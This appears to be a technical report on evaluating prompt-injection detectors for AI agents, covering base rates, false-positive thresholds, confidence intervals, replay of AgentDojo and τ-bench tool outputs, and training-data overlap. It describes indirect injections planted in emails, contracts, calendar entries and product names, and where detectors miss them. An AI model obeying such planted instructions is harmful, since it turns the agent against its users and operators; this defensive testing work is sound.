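In November 2025, Mozilla.ai published *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, which tested ten open injection detectors on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables with injected attacks from BIPIA (Yi and colleagues give 22,500 tables). Mozilla.ai used BIPIA only for attacks, so it took its benign texts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safety classifiers. It drew 11,248 prompts to match the number of emails and reused them for the tables.

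The results use precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are injected, and recall is the detection rate. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Mozilla.ai did not publish false-positive rates, but they follow approximately from its figures:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (injected texts / benign texts)

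The last column below applies this to the email results.

| Detector | Email precision | Email recall | Email F1 | Table precision | Table recall | Table F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 26% |
| Sentinel | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 6% |
| Deepset | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 56% |
| Jasper Deberta | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 56% |
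| Jasper Gelectra | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 59% |
| Pangolin | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 32% |
| Harm Guard | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 25% |
| ProtectAI Small | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 23% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3% |

Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was a strong guardrail against indirect injection because it was the only detector that did consistently well on both sets. Mozilla.ai also tested two general-purpose judge models on a separate task, spotting faulty tool calls, and their initial F1 scores were only 0.09 and 0.38.

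PIGuard's F1 rose from 0.86 on emails to 0.91 on tables, but its recall fell slightly and its false-positive rate stayed at about 26%. F1 rose only because the table test had twice as many attacks per benign prompt as the email test. A rule that flagged every text would have had an F1 of 0.67 on emails and 0.80 on tables, the same scores as Pangolin.

Sentinel's recall fell from 0.82 on BIPIA's emails to 0.02 on its tables. BIPIA inserts the same 75 test instructions into both, so the drop must come from the surrounding content, which differs in form and is about three times as long in the tables. A tester who used only emails would have ranked Sentinel first by F1.

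### Why the benign texts must match

WildGuardMix consists of chat prompts, some with a model's response, so every email and table in Mozilla.ai's test contained an attack. A rule that flagged anything laid out as an email or a table would have caught every attack with almost no false alarms, but it would flag every message in a real inbox.

Biswas accidentally built something close to this, a classifier trained on typed prompts that flagged nearly every document it received, with or without an injection. If the benign half of the test had contained only typed prompts, the classifier could have looked excellent. Released detectors can fail in the same way. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven detectors on legal contracts. The Deepset detector, which had perfect recall in Mozilla.ai's test, flagged all 510 ordinary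 contracts in a public collection.

A mismatch can also make a detector look worse than it is. According to *aiXamine* (2025), some of the benign prompts in WildGuardMix's test portion are harmless requests that researchers reworded using tricks from real attacks. A detector might flag many of these and still let ordinary emails through, so PIGuard's false-positive rate of 26% is weak evidence of how often it would flag ordinary emails.

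Liu ran a fairer version of the test, using BIPIA's own clean emails, tables and code as the benign texts. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard still caught 95.1% of the attacks, so it was detecting more than the presence of an email or table. However, its developers had trained it on other BIPIA inputs. Jasper Deberta caught only 4.9%, down from 100% in Mozilla.ai's test. Part of that drop comes from the stricter threshold, since it had also flagged more than half of the chat prompts there.

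Heimann and colleagues compared each injected contract with its original, because a contract's score after an injection depended strongly on its score before. They also added harmless text to the same contracts. A detector from Horizon Labs scored the injected version higher than the original in roughly 89% of pairs, but it also scored the version with harmless text higher in 73–83% of pairs. Much of its apparent ability to detect injections was sensitivity to any edit. The benign half of the test data should therefore include documents with a harmless insertion as well as untouched ones.

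### Testing the same attack in two channels

If a detector catches 90% of typed attacks and 60% of attacks in tool outputs, the channel may not explain the difference, because the two sets of attacks may also differ in goals and wording. A fair comparison uses the same attacks in both channels, uses separate benign texts for each channel, and measures detection at the same false-positive rate.

It is hard to use the same attack in direct and indirect tests, because a goal that is malicious when injected can be legitimate when the user types it, such as sending the user's own money somewhere. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal as an ordinary user task, to check that the agent can achieve it. A request typed by the user is an attack only if the goal is off limits to the user as well, such as revealing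 the operator's confidential instructions.

Direct and indirect attacks can use identical wording, but a detector that receives only text will then score them the same unless the surrounding text or record format differs. Comparing an attack typed on its own with the same attack inside an email returned by a tool changes both the surrounding text and the channel. A third version, in which the user pastes that email into the chat, separates the two effects.

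| Version | Injected text | Benign counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Typed alone | The attack is the whole user message | An ordinary request of similar length |
| Pasted by the user | The user message contains an email with the attack in it | The same email without the attack, and with a harmless instruction in its place |
| Returned by a tool | The tool output contains the same injected email | The same two benign emails, as tool outputs |

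Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of the surrounding text, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the channel, including the record format and any source label the detector receives.

As of December 2026, no published test of detectors appears to do all of this. Biswas, and Heimann and colleagues, each made the first comparison, which scores the same instructions alone and inside documents. In Biswas's test, ProtectAI v2's average score for harmlessly worded instructions fell from 0.52 alone to 0.07 inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model's average was near zero in both cases. These averages are not detection rates, and Biswas's documents had a median length of only 19 tokens, including the attack.

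Heimann and colleagues embedded attacks in full-length contracts and found large differences between detectors. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four chat-style attacks on their own, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. PIGuard flagged all four on their own and 54% of the contracts that contained them. Horizon Labs' detector flagged all four on their own and 99% of the contracts that contained them, but it also flagged 38% of contracts with harmless additions. Embedding an attack in a long document can greatly reduce detection, but four attacks of this style are too few to estimate reliably by how much.

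Two other studies vary the channel but test agents instead of detectors. *LivePI* (2026) places the same attacker goals in group chats, emails and documents. It uses one wording for the chats and ten for emails and documents, so its results don't separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the wording.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed the same attack text in either a tool's output or its description and tested 13 models. Moving the text changed which model had the higher attack success rate in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. Both channels are indirect, so the study does not compare direct with indirect injection. To make that comparison, a tester could also place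 the text in the user's message and record the detector's score at all three locations.

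## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The right threshold for a detector's scores depends on how many harmless texts it will process for each attack. Test sets often contain similar numbers of harmless texts and attacks, but a detector inside an agent screens every tool output, and almost all of those are harmless. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode that runs an injection probe on file reads, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools, so one long task can involve dozens of checks.

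### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent's tools return 10,000 outputs and 10 of them contain an injection. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 8 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless outputs, which adds about 100 false alarms. Only 8 of the roughly 108 alarms, or about 7%, are real.

In general, if a share π of the outputs contain an injection, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

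share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This share is the precision from the Mozilla.ai comparison. It depends heavily on π, which testers choose when they build a test set and operators rarely know. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs contained injections, 45% of the alarms would be real. *PIDS-Bench* applies the same calculation to a detector with an F1 of about 0.99. With 9 benign texts for each injection, 89% of its alarms would be real. That share falls to 43% with 99 benign texts per injection and to 7% with 999, the ratio in the example.

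### What accuracy, F1 and area under the curve leave out

Accuracy is even more misleading here than in the earlier four-cell table. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the example detector.

F1 changes with the share of attacks in the test set, as it did in the Mozilla.ai comparison. The example detector would have an F1 of 0.88 on a balanced test set and 0.14 on the 10,000 tool outputs. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, has the same weakness. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 47,611 texts, 88% of them attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an area of 0.92, but assigning scores at random would have given about 0.88. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model caught 1.2% of the attacks.

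The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the mix of injected and benign texts. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUC is the probability that a random injected text scores higher than a random benign one. But AUC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, although nobody would run a detector that flagged half of all harmless outputs. A detector could catch no attacks at false-positive rates up to 1% and every attack above that, and its AUC would still be 0.99.

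*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) reports a comparable case among jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal activations. One detector had an AUC of 0.92 on a family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them when the threshold allowed a 5% false positive rate.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that because attacks are rare, tests of injection detectors should not count a false alarm and a miss equally. They propose choosing a tolerable false-positive rate, finding the threshold that produces it, and measuring how many attacks the detector catches at that threshold. As far as they knew, nobody had proposed this for injection detectors before. Liu, who adopts the method, points to an earlier use in research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's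 training data.

Jacob and colleagues built PromptShield, a benchmark of chat requests and application prompts, then trained a detector of the same name and compared it with earlier detectors. In Liu's tests, InjecGuard, which appears in the table below, got the same scores as PIGuard.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
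| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard had the highest AUC of the earlier detectors, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. At 0.1%, Prompt Guard caught more than InjecGuard, so even comparisons at low false positive rates need to specify the rate. At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks with 2.9% false positives. Reducing false positives to about 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988. Meta had reported 71% detection at 1% false positives on its own test data.

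PromptShield's 94.8% is weak evidence of how it performs on tool outputs, because Jacob and colleagues left tool calling out of their benchmark. They also trained the detector on attacks built with some of the same methods as the test attacks, though with different source texts and wording.

Most later studies have adopted the measure. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared detectors on harmful and ordinary prompts from outside the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector with the best F1 (0.753) caught 34% of the harmful prompts, while another with an F1 of 0.750 caught 46%. Lan and colleagues tested four detectors, including a GPT-5.5 judge, and none caught more than 12.5% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

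### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

Users experience false alarms as failed tasks, and a task with several tool outputs has several chances to fail. Suppose that one flagged output is enough to block a task, as Liu assumes. A task with *n* harmless outputs then succeeds only if the detector passes all of them, so

share of harmless tasks blocked = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With five outputs per task, a 1% false-positive rate blocks about 5% of tasks and a 30% rate blocks about 83%. With 50 outputs, the 1% rate blocks about 40%. An operator willing to lose 1% of harmless tasks needs a false-positive rate of about 0.2% for five-output tasks and 0.02% for 50-output tasks.

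The formula assumes that every output has the same chance of a false alarm and that one alarm doesn't make another more likely. In practice, alarms cluster, because detectors often react to the format of a particular tool's records. Clustered alarms block fewer tasks, since several can fall in the same task. For five-output tasks, a 1% false-positive rate can block anywhere from 1% of tasks, if the alarms always come together, to 5%, if they never do. At 30%, the range is 30% to 100%. Liu's AgentDojo tasks had 3.5 outputs on average, and three detectors with false-positive rates near 30% would have blocked 54–69% of them, while the formula gives 70–74%. The gap is partly due to differences in task length.

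Clustered false alarms can also make one task impossible. If a detector flags the password tool's confirmation every time, every password change fails, even on retry. The overall false-positive rate could still be low, so testers should also calculate the rate for each tool.

An agent can sometimes finish a task even after a guardrail blocks one of its calls. *TACT-Bench* (2026) reports that one guard that checks an agent's tool calls blocked at least one call in 24.7% of harmless episodes. In about a third of those, the guard never approved a call that the agent was entitled to make, and nearly all of these episodes failed. In the rest, the agent could often continue, for instance after asking the user for confirmation. The formula therefore overstates the loss for a guardrail that lets the agent recover.

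### How low the false-positive rate should be

The 1% rate is a convention, and whether it suits a given system depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does. The table below applies PromptShield's detection rates to the earlier example of 10 injections in 10,000 outputs. The last two columns add up the harm from misses and false alarms, counting each false alarm as 1.

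| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 105 | 152 |
| 0.5% | 8.8 | 50 | 15% | 62 | 172 |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 10 | 40% | 45 | 357 |
| 0.05% | 4.8 | 5 | 49% | 57 | 530 |
| No detector | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 1,000 |

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the 1% rate is the best of the four, even though 91% of its alarms are false. If a miss does only 10 times as much harm, the 1% rate is slightly worse than having no detector, and 0.1% is best. The first ratio probably fits an agent that can send money, while the second may fit one that only summarises public web pages.

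Lan and colleagues, who use the 100-to-1 ratio as an illustration, argue that a detection rate doesn't determine what the system should do. A guardrail can also send uncertain texts to a slower reviewer. In their tests, keeping misses below 1% required sending more than 91% of texts to the reviewer, an LLM judge, and the system still blocked 41–46% of the benign ones. However, they had set the reviewer to avoid misses almost regardless of false alarms, and it flagged 98.6% of benign texts in the data used to set its threshold. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that reviewer than against using a reviewer at all.

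The opposite approach is to fix the miss rate. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for stopping jailbreaks that develop over several turns, uses malicious conversations to set a threshold that limits the share of attacks that succeed. *Conf-Guard* acknowledges that a system could meet this guarantee by halting every conversation at the start, so the guarantee means little unless the false-positive rate is also reported. The guarantee also requires future attacks to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Operators can sample their own harmless traffic at any time, but attackers decide what attacks look like, which is a practical reason to fix the false-positive rate instead.

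### Fixing the threshold before the test

If testers choose the threshold so that it flags 1% of the test's own benign texts, the test's false-positive rate is 1% by construction. An operator has to choose the threshold before the traffic arrives, and the rate on new texts will differ. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on test data and wrote afterwards that they should have used separate validation data. Liu also used the test's benign texts and notes that this favours the detectors. Akinrele and Gowda chose a threshold for F1 on validation data and froze it, but they used the test results to find the detection rate at 1% false positives. Their validation set was too small to set a threshold for 1%, because it had 41 benign texts and a single false alarm amounts to 2.4%.

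A small error in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate when many attacks have similar scores. In one test by Tehabsim and colleagues, detection of a family of jailbreaks rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

To avoid this bias, the tester first scores a calibration set of benign texts, sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it, and records the threshold. The tester then scores a separate set of benign and injected texts and reports the false-positive and detection rates on that set. All outputs from the same task, or all versions of the same email, should go into the same set. *SearchInject* (2026) follows this order in screening web-search results. Its threshold was set for a 0.5% false-positive rate on the calibration queries and stayed fixed for the test, though the paper warns that this does not guarantee 0.5% on new samples.

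The larger the calibration set, the less the false-positive rate varies by chance. If a tester places the threshold at the highest of 100 independent benign scores, the false-positive rate on similar texts will average about 1%, but one time in twenty it will exceed 3%. With the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the average is the same, but the rate will exceed 1.6% only one time in twenty. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which presents a method for setting such thresholds, recommends at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

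More calibration examples do not help if they are the wrong kind. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on a curated collection of instructions, and one detector then flagged 12–27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model it monitored. A calibration set of the same size drawn from real users lowered the rate, so the small sample was not the cause. Biswas set thresholds on ordinary typed prompts, and the detectors then flagged 13–46% of the harmless but deliberately difficult texts in NotInject. The rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, but a threshold for tool outputs should still come from the agent's own harmless tool outputs, and each channel may need its own threshold.

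Some detectors give many texts the same score, so their thresholds cannot be set precisely. In *ConformalGuard*, a GPT-4o judge's detection rate fell from 89% to 56% under a threshold calibrated for 1% false positives. Breaking ties at random raised the rate to 80%, but 17% of decisions then depended on a random number, which would be hard to explain to a user whose task had failed.

A retrained detector also needs a new threshold. *PIDS-Bench* trained one model five times, changing only the random seed, and the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five versions performed similarly at their own best thresholds, but one version's threshold could be badly wrong for another.

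### Uncertainty when attacks are few

A detection rate from a handful of attacks needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For an observed rate *p* on *n* attacks, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In the earlier example, the detector caught 8 out of 10 attacks, so p = 0.8 and z²/n = 0.384. The centre is (0.8 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.717 and the margin is 0.314 / 1.384 = 0.227. The interval runs from 49% to 94%, which is compatible with a detector that misses half of all attacks. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows it to 71–87%. Catching 10 out of 10 gives 72–100%. For that last result, the simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would wrongly give an interval of zero width.

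The same calculation applies to false positives. One false alarm in 200 benign texts is a rate of 0.5%, but the interval runs from 0.1% to 2.8%, so the test has not shown that the true rate is below 1%. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 independent benign texts with no false alarms.

The Wilson interval also assumes that the texts are independent. When they share tasks or source documents, bootstrapping is safer. The tester draws whole tasks at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recalculates the rate, repeats this about 1,000 times, and reports the middle 95% of the results. For detection at 1% false positives, the tester should also resample the calibration texts and reset the threshold each time, because the threshold is also an estimate. Neither method covers attacks unlike those in the test. For example, an interval from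 100 attacks that share one template describes only how well the detector handles that template.

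## Testing detectors on an agent's own tool outputs

A test can mislead if its texts differ from what the detector will receive, even with a sound threshold and accurate intervals. An agent's detector receives tool outputs, such as one-line confirmations, lists of transactions and records with a dozen fields. In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen released detectors and two LLM judges on the outputs of two sets of simulated tools, and compared the results with those on BIPIA's emails, tables and code. Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, one of the simulated tool sets.

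### Replaying tasks without a model

When a live agent generates the test data, the tool outputs with and without an attack may not correspond, because the model may call different tools on each run or abandon the user's task after a successful attack. Liu replaces the model with a program that makes the correct tool calls supplied with each AgentDojo task and saves each output exactly as an agent would receive it.

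The program first makes the calls in AgentDojo's ordinary environment, which contains no attacks, so all 339 outputs from the 97 tasks are benign. Liu then plants an attack at every place that AgentDojo leaves open to outsiders, such as the description of a calendar event, and makes the same calls again. Liu labels an output from this second pass injected if it differs from its clean counterpart, and benign if the two are identical, even though the environment contains attacks elsewhere. The "Password updated." record, for instance, should be the same in both passes.

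Liu first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the planted text. It failed because AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, a plain-text format for structured records. When a value runs over several lines, YAML can move the line breaks and add escape characters, so a model still receives the attack but the search doesn't find the exact string. One attack wording ran over several lines, and the search labelled every output containing it as benign. Those were 144 of the 432 injected outputs in the main AgentDojo test. With them counted as benign, a perfect detector would have appeared to flag 20% of benign outputs.

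Comparing the two passes avoids this error, but only if the tools otherwise behave identically. An operator's own tools may add a timestamp or a request number, which would make a harmless output look injected. Running the clean pass twice exposes these fields, so the tester can freeze them or leave them out of the comparison. Side effects of the planted text are harder to spot. A folder listing might show a larger file size because one file now contains an attack, although the listing itself contains none. Reading a sample of the differences can help catch these cases.

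Operators also have to supply the tool calls, since no benchmark lists the right ones for their agent. Logs of ordinary tasks are a reasonable source. The replay should run on a copy of the system filled with invented data, because a real inbox may already contain an injection that would contaminate the clean pass.

### The test sets and the detectors

Liu's main AgentDojo test uses three of the benchmark's attack wordings, and a second test uses five others. The other agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its tools return JSON, another format for structured records. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 benign outputs. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added InjecAgent's attacks to product names in the retailer's catalogue and obtained 584 injected outputs. A marketplace seller could plausibly write such product names. The BIPIA test has 1,200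 clean texts and 2,435 injected ones. Its attacks all come from the half that BIPIA reserves for testing.

The detectors include the most downloaded ones on Hugging Face and several from 2026 designed for agents. Liu ran each as its documentation instructs, so most cut off long texts, some after 512 tokens. A few of their misses may therefore be attacks that appeared after the cutoff. Both Prompt Guard generations and Sheltron, one of the 2026 detectors, processed long texts in segments, and Liu used the highest segment score.

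Liu excluded two popular detectors, Deepset and Fmops, as unusable. Each flagged all the study's benign software documentation excerpts and more than three quarters of the clean AgentDojo outputs. Fmops also flagged two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today."

The table shows false-positive rates at each detector's default threshold and detection rates at the threshold that gives 1% false positives on the same test set. The AgentDojo detection rates are for the three main wordings.

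| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
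| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| TestSavant | 3.2% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| Jasper Deberta | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
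| ProtectAI Small | 12.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

### False alarms carry over between agents

The detectors' false-positive rates range from zero to 93%, and the outputs they wrongly flag contain no instructions. If one flagged output blocks a task, Jasper Deberta would stop 98% of AgentDojo's tasks and nearly all of τ-bench's, while Horizon Labs would stop none of AgentDojo's and 1.6% of τ-bench's.

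A detector that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other. Liu measures this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that has nothing to do with τ-bench. It compares two rankings pair by pair. If C pairs of detectors are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the rankings of 15 detectors by false positives on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, τ is 0.67 (p = 0.001), which means that about five in six of the 105 detector pairs keep their order. The two benchmarks have different authors, tools and record formats, so this is fair evidence that a detector's tendency to flag tool outputs will also appear on a third agent.

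Testing a detector on ordinary prose is a poor substitute for testing it on the agent's own tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but it flagged 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. Prismor showed the opposite pattern, flagging 58% of the general text and 6.5% of AgentDojo's tool outputs.

Liu calculated the blocked tasks without running an agent, but tests with live agents also show that detectors can reduce task completion. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested a detector built on DeBERTa, the small language model behind PIGuard and the ProtectAI classifiers. With no attack present, the detector cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 62% to 39% (60 tasks to 38). That loss is smaller than under Liu's rule, by which PIGuard would block 60% of tasks and ProtectAI v2 69%. As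 in *TACT-Bench*, the agent could probably finish some tasks despite a blocked output.

The damage was worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. According to *ActGuard* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 47% of the tasks without a detector and under 2% with ProtectAI's. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives identical figures for the same kinds of task, so the two papers probably share one set of runs and should count as one result. *AutoDojo* also reports that PIGuard lowered average completion from 47% to 25% with GPT-4o-mini and from 37% to 5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a Prompt Guard filter lowered it only to 42% and 33% respectively. The detectors rank in the same order in Liu's replay, which needs no model and is much cheaper to run.

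### Detection carries over poorly

For detection at 1% false positives, the rank correlation τ between AgentDojo and τ-bench is 0.28, so about 64% of pairs of detectors keep their order. It is 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, which is about what random ordering would give. None of these correlations is statistically significant. A detector's rank on one benchmark is therefore little help in predicting its rank on another, though a sample of fifteen detectors is too small to prove that the rankings are unrelated.

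PIGuard shows the most striking reversal. Mozilla.ai had recommended it in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* based on its results on BIPIA, where it catches 95.1% of attacks at 1% false positives. On AgentDojo, it catches 2.1% at the same false positive rate. At its default threshold, it flags 73% of the injected AgentDojo outputs but also 20% of the benign ones. Many benign outputs score as high as the attacks, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also misses nearly all the attacks.

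Between the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench, Prismor falls from 72.2% to 15.2%, while Sheltron rises from 20.1% to 95.2%. Horizon Labs and Wolf Defender are the top two on AgentDojo and stay above 90% on τ-bench, where only Sheltron ranks between them. The two Prompt Guard 2 models catch around 60–70% of injections on both benchmarks, with almost no false alarms.

τ-bench differs from AgentDojo in both its tools and its attacks, so it is hard to tell which causes these shifts. Changing only the attack wording within AgentDojo made less difference. On the five other wordings, Horizon Labs caught 87.9%, Wolf Defender 83.9%, Prismor 79.4%, and the larger and smaller Prompt Guard 2 models 78.8% and 63.6%. But this is a mild change, because all eight wordings come from AgentDojo's own collection and address the model openly. Planting AgentDojo's attacks in τ-bench's product names would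 separate the effect of the tools from that of the attacks.

The AgentDojo test also has a weakness in its benign texts. Each attack wording changes 144 of the 339 outputs, and only the 195 unchanged outputs serve as benign texts. These come from places where outsiders can't write. The clean versions of the other 144, which have the same format and contents as the attacked outputs, are not used to set the threshold.

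The omission matters a great deal for PIGuard. Liu's published rates imply that, at the default threshold, PIGuard flags 39 (20%) of the 195 untouched outputs and about 61 (42%) of the other 144 when they contain no attack. Its 73% detection rate at that threshold therefore overstates its ability to recognise attacks, since it would have flagged many of those outputs anyway. ProtectAI v2 does worse, flagging 59% of the outputs with an attack and about 44% of the same outputs without one. Heimann and colleagues' contracts showed the same problem. Anyone repeating the replay should add the clean version of every injected output to the benign half. Liu's τ-bench test already does this, because it uses the whole clean set.

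The 585 benign outputs also include only 195 distinct texts, each counted three times, because the three wordings don't change them. A limit of 1% allows only one or two of these texts to be flagged, so one unusual output can shift the threshold a lot. The Llama judge's detection rate on AgentDojo is 55.3%, but the 95% interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu attributes this width to a few benign outputs with high scores. The Qwen judge's interval is much narrower, at 52.5% to 62.7%.

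Liu set thresholds on the test's own benign texts and used only fixed attacks from public benchmarks. An attacker who designed an attack against a particular detector would succeed more often, so the detection figures are upper bounds. The false-positive rates will also differ in use, because real tools return messier text than simulated ones. Liu expects the relative findings to hold up better, especially those on which detectors flag too many tool outputs.

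### Checking what a detector has already seen

A detector can score well because it recognises injections or because its developers trained it on similar examples. Liu could check which was true for two detectors with public training data.

Liu searched PIGuard's training set for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 of each clean BIPIA text, after normalizing whitespace and capitalization. The set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These include 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half, 6 of its 50 code attacks, and 31% of its clean emails. None of the attacks from the test half appear.

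BIPIA's own split between training and test attacks does little to remove this advantage. PIGuard's detection rate fell from 97.9% to 95.1% when Liu restricted the test to unseen attacks. Both sets of attacks come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of text, so the test set mostly measures whether the detector can catch attacks similar to the training ones.

PIGuard's training set includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts, each paired with a generic task, rather than inside tool outputs. Liu compared these 53 attacks with the other nine in identical surroundings on τ-bench. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training set and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, so training on the attack text gave it no visible advantage.

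Nine unfamiliar attacks are a small sample. If Liu's test used all 62 attacks equally often, about 85 outputs contained an unfamiliar one, and the 95% interval for that group would run from roughly 45% to 66%, or wider because the outputs share attacks. The comparison rules out a large benefit from familiarity with the text, but not a small one.

In the other case, Horizon Labs, the developers published the script that assembles the detector's training data. Liu found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in the five public datasets of agent or tool-output injections that the script uses. The detector still led both agent benchmarks. Its training data resembles the benchmarks in form, since both contain structured tool outputs with instructions planted inside. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form, and that this resemblance matters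 more than having seen particular attacks.

The other detectors fit this explanation less neatly. Sheltron was also trained on agent inputs, according to its documentation, yet it catches only a fifth of AgentDojo's attacks. Both Prompt Guard 2 models do fairly well on the agent benchmarks, although their documentation mentions no agent data. Training on tool outputs seems to help, but it isn't enough on its own, and a detector can do moderately well without it. *INFUSE* (2026), which ran 19 models through more than 41,000 attacked tasks, does support the general point that skill in one form of text transfers badly to another. It found that safety classifiers designed for chat transferred poorly to injections in an agent's environment.

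A search for exact copies gives only a lower bound on overlap because it misses paraphrases, and it can't be run on unpublished data. For example, Wolf Defender's documentation reports an evaluation on a benchmark made from AgentDojo's attacks, but its training data is private. Its 73.8% on AgentDojo is therefore harder to trust than Horizon Labs' 82.2%. An operator can avoid this problem by writing new attacks for the replay and keeping them private.

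### Giving the detector the user's request

Liu's judges, which receive the user's request and the first 6,000 characters of the tool output, catch 54–78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, a respectable rate for general models with no special training. The Llama judge's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release, so it cannot have memorised that benchmark. Both judges still did worse than Horizon Labs and Wolf Defender, and they require running a model of seven or eight billion parameters on every output.

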